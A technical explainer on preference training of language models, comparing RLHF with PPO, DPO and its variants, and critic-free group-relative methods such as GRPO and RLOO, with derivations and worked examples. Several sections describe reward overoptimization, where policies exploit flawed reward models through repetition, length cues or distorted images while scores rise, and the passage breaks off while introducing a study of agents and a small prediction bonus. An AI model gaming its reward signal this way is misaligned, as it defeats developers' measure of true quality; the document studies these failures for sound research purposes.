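# Preference optimization without a critic or a reward model: what it saves and what protection it removes

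## What the reward model and the critic do in preference training

Preference optimization is the stage of language-model training in which developers use people's choices between answers to change how a model responds. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the internet. Preference training is needed because predicting web text is a different goal from following a user's instructions. The classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses two helper networks: a reward model, which scores answers, and a critic, which predicts those scores. Among newer methods, direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model, and group-relative methods such as GRPO have no critic. Omitting either network saves computing and engineering effort, but each omission removes a different function.

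### From comparisons to a score

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and treat it as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates answers, the answers are scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This takes far more scores than people can supply. The best-known version of this method is described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors labeled data for the project, but the reinforcement learning stage used 256,000 answers, which a reward model scored in place of the contractors.

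The pipeline begins with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The resulting policy already follows instructions fairly well. Later training uses a copy of it, called the reference model, to limit how far the policy drifts.

Next comes the reward model. Labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and each ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairs with a winner and a loser. The reward model is itself a language model, with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. To turn pairs into numbers, developers assume a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

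P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two answers, and the left side is the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂. The score of answer y to prompt x is r(x, y), and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights, written φ, to minimize the average over all labeled pairs of

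−log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l))

where y_w is the winning answer and y_l the losing one. Only the gap between scores enters the formula, so adding five points to every score would change nothing. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scale until the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. A score of 1.2 means little without another score to set beside it.

InstructGPT's reward models mispredicted more than a quarter of labelers' choices, slightly more often than the labelers disagreed with one another. In a test that split the labelers into five groups, the models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labelers whose data they had trained on and 69.6% of the choices of labelers in the group held out of training. The labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

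### Optimizing the policy against the score

In the last stage the policy trains against the reward model. The usual objective, in the form that Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give it, is to choose the policy π_θ that maximizes

E[r_φ(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x))

Here θ stands for the policy's weights, and E for the average over prompts x from the training set and answers y that the policy itself writes. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, π_ref. It is the average of log[π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the policy's own answers, and it is zero when the two models agree exactly. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

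The penalty can be small. OpenAI used a coefficient of β = 0.02 for InstructGPT. If training makes an answer 100 times more likely than it was under the reference model, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 4.6 and the penalty is about 0.09 points, which a modest gain in score outweighs. *Baichuan 2* (2023) describes a Chinese open model trained with a coefficient that started at 0.2 and decayed to 0.005. According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single style of answer and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model saw in training.

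The algorithm that does the maximizing is usually Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). In its standard form it holds four networks, which Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, list as the minimum:

| Network | Starting point | During PPO | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy (or actor) | Supervised model | Trained | The answers |
| Reference model | Supervised model | Frozen | Probabilities for the KL penalty |
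| Reward model | Model fitted to comparisons | Frozen | One score per finished answer |
| Critic (or value network) | Usually a copy of the reward model | Trained | A running prediction of the reward |

*ReaL* (2024), a paper on making RLHF run faster, divides one round of training into six operations. The policy writes a batch of answers. The reward model, the reference model and the critic each process those answers once. Then the policy and the critic are each updated.

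### What the critic adds

Preference training uses a critic because raw scores are a noisy training signal. Suppose nearly every answer to a prompt scores around 4, and the policy writes one that scores 4.2 and another that scores 3.8. An update proportional to the raw score makes both answers more likely, by almost the same amount. Over many samples this shared push cancels out and the small difference remains, but the shared push makes up most of the update from any single batch. If the critic's estimate of 4 is subtracted from each score, the better answer gets +0.2 and the worse one −0.2, so even a single update makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely.

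The number subtracted is the baseline, and the remainder is the advantage, which measures how much better an answer did than expected. If the baseline does not depend on which answer the policy wrote, subtracting it reduces the variance of the updates without changing their average. In PPO the critic provides the baseline. It is trained with a squared-error loss to predict the actual rewards. PPO then limits how much each update can exploit the advantage. With the setting that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, once an answer's probability has moved about 20% in the favored direction, moving it further in the same update does not improve the training objective.

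The critic also makes a prediction after every token, whereas the reward model gives one score for a complete answer. If the prediction rises from 3.9 to 4.3 over a sentence, PPO can credit that sentence instead of spreading the credit over the whole answer. PPO usually computes this credit with generalized advantage estimation, which uses the critic's predictions in place of part of the later reward. A poor critic can therefore bias the updates as well as fail to reduce their variance.

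### The evaluator and the critic

The reward model scores answers, while the critic predicts the score that the policy's answer to a prompt will get. The two are easy to confuse, especially when the critic starts as a copy of the reward model. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, using 6 billion parameters for each. Training then updates the critic and leaves the reward model fixed. If the reward model scores a certain answer at 1.5 at the start of training, it still scores that answer at 1.5 at the end. The critic's prediction for the same prompt may meanwhile rise from 0.5 to 1.4, because the policy's typical answer has improved.

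The critic also learns nothing directly from human choices. It trains on rewards, which are the reward model's scores minus the KL penalty. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) compared critics that started from the reward model with critics that started from the supervised model with a randomly initialized output layer. Training converged to similar results in both cases, which suggests that the critic does not need to have learned to score preferences beforehand.

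The evaluator is whatever decides which answers are better. In RLHF it is the reward model, but in other methods it can be a rule-based checker, a judge model, a set of labels or the policy itself. The critic is never the evaluator, so the standard for a good answer remains when the critic is removed, though PPO then needs another baseline. A method without a reward model has to get that standard from another source.

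### A frozen evaluator can still be wrong

A separate reward model provides one safeguard during PPO: training can raise the score by changing the answers, but not by changing how they are scored. The score enters the calculation as a fixed number, and the policy's gradient (the direction in which training moves the weights) changes only the policy.

The evaluator can share memory with the policy as long as it stays frozen. In Hydra-PPO, a PPO variant built by Santacroce and colleagues, a single base network fills all four roles. The policy and the critic each get a small set of extra trainable weights, and switching these off recovers the reference model and the reward model. The evaluator shares nearly all its weights with the policy, but PPO still cannot change it.

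Freezing the reward model does not correct the mistakes already in it. Rafailov and colleagues give two common explanations for why policies exploit these mistakes. One is that the policy keeps producing answers unlike those in the comparison data, and the reward model may score some of these far too high. The other is that the reward model may also have learned a spurious cue, such as length. Santacroce and colleagues had this kind of problem with questions from the StackExchange forums. Their models often learned to repeat their answers during PPO training, and one PPO-trained model had an expected win rate of 49.4%, as judged by GPT-4, against 51.7% for the supervised model it started from. They attribute such losses to flaws in the reward model, although Hydra-PPO avoided the repetition on the same data.

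Freezing the reward model makes one problem worse, because a frozen model isn't corrected when it scores strange new answers too highly. The remedy is to collect fresh comparisons of the current policy's answers, fit a new reward model and train the policy again. Ouyang and colleagues described this loop, but most of their comparisons still came from supervised policies.

### Overoptimization

Overoptimization occurs when further training improves the training objective while true quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) provide the standard measurement of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels are too expensive to collect at every step of training, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labelers. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters,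 on those labels, then optimized against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b for constants fitted separately for each method, the gold score followed

- R(d) = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score;
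- R(d) = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning with PPO.

Quality peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for PPO. A smaller b therefore lets optimization go further before quality drops, and b shrank as the proxy grew. More comparison data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Policy size had little effect on where the peak fell, since policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached it at almost the same KL divergence.

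Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, with no measurable gain in the gold score. In effect, the penalty stopped training early. They warned that this finding may depend heavily on training settings, but it gives reason to doubt that the penalty alone protects a policy from a flawed reward model.

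Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score to two kinds of error. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, the gold score would lag behind the proxy's but never fall. The fall requires a second kind of error, most likely that the link between the two scores breaks once answers are unlike those in the training data. Because the experiment uses a gold model in place of a person, it cannot capture cases in which labelers choose an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues also did not expect policies of that strength to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

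In a recent follow-up, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a ceiling on the gain that optimization can achieve with a given amount of data. The ceiling grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the allowed KL divergence. They tested the data side of the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Taken at face value, the law implies that this five-hundredfold increase in data raises the ceiling by only about 40%. The evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula, because in their main test √log M explained 99.2% of the variation and plain log M explained 99.0%. They also selected and reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training a policy, so the law remains untested for PPO.

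### Three protections

A separate reward model could protect developers in three ways, and the case against removing it depends on how much each is worth.

Inspectability means being able to query the evaluator, interpret its scores and examine how it reaches them. An explicit reward model is easy to query. Stiennon and colleagues, for instance, altered summaries by hand and automatically to see how the changes affected their reward model's scores. Working out why several billion weights produce a given score is much harder, so an explicit reward model offers only part of this protection.

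Separate auditing means testing, versioning and correcting the reward model independently of the policy it trains. The five-group test of InstructGPT's reward models was such an audit, and it needed no PPO run. OpenAI also used a single reward model to train policies of three sizes and to pick the best versions of comparison models trained on public datasets. A developer who finds a fault in a reward model can fit a corrected version and compare the two on the same answers before deciding whether to retrain a policy.

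Resistance to overoptimization means how far training can go before true quality stalls or falls, and how steeply it declines afterwards. An explicit reward model does not guarantee this resistance, since Gao and colleagues found that quality fell in pipelines with a separate, frozen reward model. A fair test of a method without one is whether quality peaks sooner or drops faster than it does under RLHF.

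## How direct preference optimization turns the policy into its own reward function

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the same labeled pairs that RLHF uses to fit a reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Their derivation shows that every policy is the best possible policy for some reward function, which a developer can compute from the policy's own probabilities. Fitting the policy to people's choices therefore also fits a reward function.

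In an early test on summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the DPO policy's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a PPO policy that started from the same 6-billion-parameter model. Developers soon adopted the method. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that used DPO or a variant.

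### The best policy for a given reward

The derivation starts from the RLHF objective, which is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Take any fixed reward function r. The KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's answers, so both parts fit under one average, which the policy should maximize:

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimize:

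E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β]

Since r/β equals log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm. The expression then compares π(y | x) with the product π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Over all possible answers these products do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Their sum is the partition function:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Dividing each product by Z(x) gives a proper probability distribution, at the cost of an extra term, −log Z(x), which the policy cannot affect. The rest of the expression is the KL divergence between the policy and this new distribution. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore the new distribution itself:

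π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Suppose only two answers are possible, the reference model gives each a 50% chance, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The best policy then writes the better answer 73% of the time with β = 1 and more than 99.99% of the time with β = 0.1.

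Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers, and real policies have far too many for anyone to compute it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. In RLHF, PPO avoids computing the sum by sampling answers and adjusting the policy step by step.

### Solving for the reward

Rafailov and colleagues used the formula in the opposite direction. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its best policy:

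r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The unknown Z(x) is still there. However, the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers and cancels:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(β log(π_r(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log(π_r(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)))

This formula predicts people's choices from two sets of probabilities, with no reward function in it. The last step is to put the policy in training, π_θ, in place of the unknown best policy, and to adjust its weights until the recorded choices are as likely as possible. The resulting DPO loss is the average over all labeled pairs of

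−log σ(r̂_θ(x, y_w) − r̂_θ(x, y_l)), where r̂_θ(x, y) = β log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

This is the loss developers use to fit a reward model, with the implicit reward r̂_θ in place of the reward model's score. The implicit reward is positive when the policy is more likely than the reference model to write the answer, and negative when it is less likely.

A DPO training step resembles supervised learning. The policy and the reference model each compute the probability of the two recorded answers, and the step adjusts the policy's weights to lower the loss. Because the policy generates no new answers during training, DPO needs no critic, which exists to reduce the noise that comes from sampling. In Rafailov and colleagues' analysis, β log Z(x) acts as a baseline in the reinforcement learning version of the problem, and without it the updates can be very noisy. PPO can learn such a baseline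 with a critic, while in DPO the term cancels.

### A worked example

This example uses one labeled pair and β = 0.1. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the numbers are large and negative.

| Answer | Log-probability under the policy | Log-probability under the reference model | Difference | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −42 | +2 | +0.2 |
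| Rejected | −45 | −41 | −4 | −0.4 |

The policy is about 7 times more likely than the reference model to write the chosen answer and about 55 times less likely to write the rejected one. The implicit rewards are 0.2 for the chosen answer and −0.4 for the rejected one, so the margin is 0.6. The modeled probability that a person prefers the chosen answer is σ(0.6), or about 0.65, and the loss is −log 0.65, or about 0.44. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are usually identical, so both implicit rewards are zero, the modeled probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69.

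Only the margin affects the loss. If the policy's log-probabilities were −46 and −51, the implicit rewards would be −0.4 and −1.0, and the loss would again be 0.44, even though the chosen answer would be less likely than before training. This drop in the chosen answer's likelihood often happens in real DPO runs.

### The gradient and the role of β

The gradient of the loss shows which pairs drive training:

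−β E[σ(r̂_θ(x, y_l) − r̂_θ(x, y_w)) · (∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x))]

A training step moves against this gradient, so the second factor raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's. The first factor is a weight equal to the current probability, under the implicit reward, that the rejected answer is better. It starts at 0.5 for every pair and has dropped to 0.35 in the worked example. It would be 0.95 if the rejected answer's reward were three points higher than the chosen answer's, and 0.05 if it were three points lower. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the implicit reward still ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method without this weight, the language model could degenerate.

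In DPO, the same weights produce the answers and define the implicit reward, so each update changes both, whereas PPO keeps the reward model frozen. Only the preference labels and the reference model stay fixed in DPO.

The coefficient β converts log-probability differences into reward. An implicit reward one point higher for one answer than for another corresponds to a prediction that people choose it 73% of the time. To produce that one-point difference with β = 0.1, the policy has to shift the log-probability gap between the two answers by 10 relative to the reference model. With β = 0.5, a shift of 2 is enough, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization.

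RLHF uses β to scale a KL penalty measured on answers the policy generates during training. DPO has no separate penalty. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, the KL constraint enters only through the reference model in the loss, so how strongly it restrains the policy depends on the labels. If 73 of 100 labelers choose the first answer, the loss for that pair is lowest at a margin of one point, but if the pair has only one label, a wider margin always lowers the loss. This is one reason that, according to *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), DPO needs a large β to avoid overfitting.

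### What the implicit reward fixes and what it leaves open

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the gap between two answers' scores, so comparisons cannot determine a reward function completely. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt also leaves the best policy unchanged, because it favors no answer over another. This amount can differ between prompts, so Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent when their difference depends only on the prompt.

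They prove that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, each such family of equivalent functions contains exactly one member that has the form of an implicit reward, the one for which Z(x) = 1. In the earlier example with two possible answers and β = 1, the original rewards of 1 and 0 become implicit rewards of 0.38 and −0.62. Both are lower by 0.62, so they are still one point apart.

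For this reason an implicit reward can rank two answers to the same prompt but cannot show which of two prompts received the better answer. If all possible answers to a prompt were equally good, or all equally bad, the best policy would match the reference model and every implicit reward would be zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that scores from an explicit reward model have the same prompt-dependent ambiguity.

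Unlike an explicit score, the implicit reward also depends on the reference model. If the policy from the worked example keeps its log-probabilities of −40 and −45, but a different reference model gives the same answers −38 and −46, the implicit rewards become −0.2 and +0.1, and the rejected answer now scores higher. Someone who has a DPO-trained policy but not its reference model cannot compute the implicit reward.

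### Reading the reward token by token

Because an answer's log-probability is a sum over tokens, its implicit reward is a sum too, with one term for each token:

β log(π_θ(token | text so far) / π_ref(token | text so far))

The original derivation treats the whole answer as a single choice and doesn't interpret these terms individually. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) interprets them by treating writing as a series of choices, one per token. It uses two standard quantities from reinforcement learning. The Q-function, Q, is the total reward expected after choosing a particular token and continuing as well as possible. The value function, V, is the total expected from the text so far, before that choice. Both totals account for the KL penalty. Under that penalty, the best policy picks each token with probability exp((Q − V)/β).

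Language models use the same exponential rule to convert the raw scores for each token, called logits, into probabilities. The logits of any language model, even one that has never had preference training, are therefore the Q-values of some reward function. DPO adjusts the weights so that this reward function agrees with people's choices.

From these definitions Rafailov and colleagues derive what a single token's implicit reward measures in an optimal policy:

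reward for the token + V(text after the token) − V(text before the token)

A token's implicit reward is its own reward plus the change it makes in the expected future reward. Suppose people penalize a finished summary for stating a wrong figure. The expected reward drops as soon as the figure appears, so the implicit penalty falls on the figure and not on the final word. PPO relies on its critic for this kind of credit assignment. When the implicit rewards are summed over the whole answer, the intermediate expectations cancel, leaving the total reward minus the reward expected from the prompt alone. This is the same prompt-dependent shift as before.

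In the paper's demonstration, the researchers used a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit summaries. They took a correct summary of a post about an entry-level job offer, raised the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and called the job a management position. The implicit reward changed mainly at the false words. This is encouraging, but the paper shows only a handful of examples and doesn't measure an error rate.

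They also tested beam search, which builds several partial answers at once and keeps the most probable. If the theory is right, a search for probable text under a DPO policy is also a search for high-reward text. Keeping five candidates raised the win rate against people's preferred summaries by 10–15%, with GPT-4 as the judge. Larger searches produced much longer summaries and lower win rates.

Token-level scores are also ambiguous. If we choose any function of the text so far and add its change at each token to that token's reward, the best policy and the predicted choices stay the same. Labels on whole answers therefore cannot determine how much credit each word deserves. A map of token scores shows how the policy has distributed the credit, which may differ from what the labelers had in mind.

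### Other losses, with and without a reference model

Researchers call DPO and related methods direct alignment algorithms. These methods all fit the policy to labeled answers but use different losses, and some leave out the reference model.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues introduced identity preference optimization (IPO) in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They object to an assumption DPO inherits from RLHF, that a score for each answer can stand in for choices between pairs. IPO instead aims to raise the probability that the policy's answers beat those of a fixed comparison policy, again with a KL penalty, here weighted by τ. In practice, it sets a target for the log-probability gap relative to the reference model and penalizes any deviation from it. The gap in the worked example is 2 − (−4) = 6. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so IPO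 would narrow the gap, while DPO would keep widening it.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can meet a fixed target exactly and still favor the rejected answer if the reference model favors that answer by more than the target.

*SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) adapts sequence likelihood calibration to human feedback. The method directly compares the policy's log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected answers, and trains the policy to favor the chosen answer until the gap between them reaches a set size. A second term trains the policy to imitate good answers.

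Kahneman-Tversky optimization, from *KTO* (2024), replaces preference pairs with a label marking each answer as desirable or undesirable. It compares each answer's implicit reward with a baseline based on the average KL divergence. Because it doesn't subtract a second answer's reward, the prompt-dependent term no longer cancels, so the level of the implicit reward affects training.

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) starts from a mismatch in DPO, whose reward is relative to a reference model even though a deployed policy generates text without one. After DPO training, the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the paper's training pairs. SimPO makes that average the reward, removes the reference model and trains the chosen answer's reward to exceed the rejected answer's by a margin γ. It also has no KL penalty, but Meng and colleagues report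 that the policy stayed close to its starting point, which they attribute partly to a small learning rate and varied data.

Odds ratio preference optimization (*ORPO*, 2024) combines preference training with supervised fine-tuning. Its loss is the usual imitation loss plus a term that compares the odds of the chosen answer with the odds of the rejected one. It needs no reference model.

In the table, h is the log-probability gap relative to the reference model (6 in the worked example), r̂ is the implicit reward, and n is an answer's length in tokens. For ORPO, the odds are p/(1 − p), where log p is the average log-probability per token. The developer chooses δ, λ, γ and τ, and z is KTO's baseline.

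| Method | Loss | Reference model in the loss | What plays the part of a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βh) | Yes | Log-probability relative to the reference |
| IPO | (h − 1/(2τ))² | Yes | Log-probability relative to the reference |
| KTO | −λ σ(r̂ − z) if desirable; −λ σ(z − r̂) if undesirable | Yes | Log-probability relative to the reference |
| SLiC-HF | max(0, δ − log π(y_w) + log π(y_l)) − λ log π(y_w) | No | Log-probability |
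| SimPO | −log σ((β/n_w) log π(y_w) − (β/n_l) log π(y_l) − γ) | No | Average log-probability per token |
| ORPO | −log p(y_w) − λ log σ(log odds(y_w) − log odds(y_l)) | No | Log-odds of the average token probability |

Methods with a reference model keep a score that isolates what preference training changed. This score means something different in IPO than in DPO, because the optimal IPO policy favors answers by how often they win comparisons rather than by a Bradley–Terry score. SLiC-HF, SimPO and ORPO keep only a measure of how likely the policy is to produce an answer. This measure mixes the effect of people's choices with what was already probable after pretraining, so a stock phrase can score well even if no labeler preferred it.

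### When DPO and RLHF reach the same policy

Rafailov and colleagues present DPO as a different way to optimize the same objective as RLHF. With the same comparisons, reference model and β, the two methods arrive at the same policy under four premises:

- People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The cancellation of Z(x) relies on it. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices.
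- The policy class is rich enough. The formula for the best policy assumes that training can set the probability of each answer freely, whereas in a real network a change to one answer also alters others. RLHF needs a reward model flexible enough to represent people's scores as well.
- The data cover the answers that matter. The DPO loss constrains only the answers in the labeled pairs. RLHF fits its reward model to the same pairs and then applies it to whatever the policy writes. The two methods must agree about an unfamiliar answer only if the comparisons determine its score.
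- Optimization is exact. DPO has to reach the minimum of its loss, and RLHF has to find both the best-fitting reward model and the best policy for it.

Theorists usually state such premises. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), for example, assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and a sufficiently rich policy class, and requires coverage for its results. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the reference model must also not favor rejected answers too strongly. However, their own formulas give DPO and RLHF the same best policy whether or not this condition holds.

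The four premises are demanding, and each can fail in practice. When one does, the DPO loss may keep falling while the policy moves away from the one RLHF would have produced.

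## How group-relative methods replace the critic, and what its removal changes

Group-relative methods keep most of RLHF, including an evaluator that scores the policy's answers during training, but they drop the critic. They instead compute the baseline from the scores of the policy's other answers to the same prompt.

The two best-known group-relative methods are REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). They use almost the same baseline, but GRPO also divides each score's difference from the baseline by the spread of the group's scores. Several well-documented training failures come from that division and others come from a faulty reward, but few have been traced to the missing critic.

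### Two ways to compare a group of answers

REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992. It raises the log-probability of each answer in proportion to its reward, which makes for noisy updates unless something supplies a baseline. RLOO draws k answers to each prompt and gives each answer its own baseline, the average reward of the other k − 1. *Aligning to What?* (2025) writes the resulting update as

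(1/k) Σᵢ [Rᵢ − (1/(k − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} Rⱼ] ∇ log π_θ(yᵢ | x)

where Rᵢ is the evaluator's score for answer yᵢ minus the KL penalty. Because the baseline leaves out the answer's own reward, the estimate of the advantage is unbiased, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes.

*Back to Basics* (2024), the paper that brought RLOO to language models, argues that PPO is needlessly complicated for a policy that already writes well before reinforcement learning starts. In its experiments, even plain REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, and RLOO beat both PPO and DPO on every dataset and model.

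GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A training step runs as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of G answers to one prompt.
2. The evaluator gives each answer a score, r₁ to r_G.
3. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).
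4. The update applies Aᵢ to every token of answer i, with PPO's limit on how far one update can usefully move a probability.

GRPO subtracts the KL penalty from the training objective, whereas RLOO subtracts it from each reward. GRPO's group mean also includes the answer's own score, but this matters little. In a group of G answers, an answer's distance from the group mean is always (G − 1)/G times its distance from the mean of the others, so with eight answers every advantage shrinks by one eighth.

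The real difference between the two advantages is therefore the division. Dr. GRPO, a variant from 2025, omits it and uses rᵢ − mean(r). It also corrects GRPO's bias toward long wrong answers. GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each answer, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth as much downward push per token as a wrong answer of 100 tokens.

### The scores still come from an evaluator

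GRPO compares each answer's score with the average for its group, so the scores themselves must come from another source. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* describes GRPO as needing no estimated reward model, which is true only where a rule can supply the scores, for example by comparing a final answer with a known solution. Researchers call this case reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

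The first GRPO run used a reward model. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, DeepSeek trained the reward model with the Math-Shepherd procedure and ran GRPO on 144,000 prompts. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. Other researchers have since run GRPO on scores from image-preference models, on scores from language models that grade answers against a rubric, and on sums of several such scores.

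Dropping the critic saves memory but keeps the evaluator, so a developer who uses GRPO with an explicit reward model can audit that model just as with PPO. The evaluator's mistakes also still affect training.

### A worked example

Suppose a reward model gives four answers the scores 0.70, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.73. Their mean is 0.71 and their standard deviation is about 0.012. On another prompt, a checker marks four answers as wrong, right, wrong and right, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5.

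| Method | Advantages for 0.70, 0.71, 0.70, 0.73 | Advantages for 0, 1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −0.82, 0, −0.82, +1.63 | −1, +1, −1, +1 |
| Dr. GRPO | −0.01, 0, −0.01, +0.02 | −0.5, +0.5, −0.5, +0.5 |
| RLOO | −0.013, 0, −0.013, +0.027 | −0.67, +0.67, −0.67, +0.67 |

GRPO reinforces the answer that scored 0.73 more strongly than a correct answer on the other prompt. If the reward model uses the Bradley–Terry scale, a lead of 0.03 over the lowest-scoring answers means that people would prefer the 0.73 answer to one of them less than 51% of the time. Without the division by the group's standard deviation, the correct answer's advantage is 25 times as large as that of the 0.73 answer, which better reflects how informative the two scores are.

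Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores makes the size of an update independent of the reward's units and gives extra weight to rare successes. In GRPO, a correct answer gets an advantage of +2.6 if it is the only one in a group of eight, compared with +1 if half the group is right. The problem is that the division scales up even a tiny spread in scores as if it were meaningful. The advantages vanish only when all the scores are identical.

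Many PPO implementations also rescale advantages, but usually over a batch of many prompts, so a near-tie on one prompt stays small relative to a decisive difference on another. The problem in the example comes from rescaling each prompt's advantages separately, which a method can avoid without a critic.

### When the division amplifies trivial differences

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) observed this effect in image generation and named it the illusory advantage. They trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with GRPO on 5,000 prompts, generating eight images for each. The reward models scored each image separately and often gave similar images nearly identical scores. The gradient contains a factor of 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of those scores, so the closer the scores are, the more the gaps between them are magnified.

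Reward scores kept rising during training while the pictures got worse. One reward model, HPSv2, pushed the generator toward oversaturated colors, and another, UnifiedReward, pushed it toward an unnaturally dark style. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged how well the images followed 600 test prompts, and scored the original generator 61.3, the HPSv2 version 58.8 and the UnifiedReward version 63.6. Three other automatic quality scores, none of them used in training, failed to reflect the damage and rose even for the HPSv2 version.

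To fix this, Wang and colleagues had a model compare the images in pairs and used each image's share of wins as its reward. This version, Pref-GRPO, scored 69.5. The result supports pairwise comparison, but it's weaker evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, because Pref-GRPO still does that and also uses a different evaluator. If a judge ranks four images consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the best image gets an advantage of +1.34 however slight its lead. Wang and colleagues argue that smaller advantages would slow the drift but not stop it, because the reward models prefer the distorted images. Their case therefore involves both a faulty reward and a formula that magnifies it.

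Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tests this more directly by removing only the division. Wang trained language-model agents on multi-step tasks, including ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. An agent earned 10 points for completing a task. It could also earn a bonus for predicting what it would observe next, but this came to at most 0.1 points over a whole attempt, or 1% of the reward for success.

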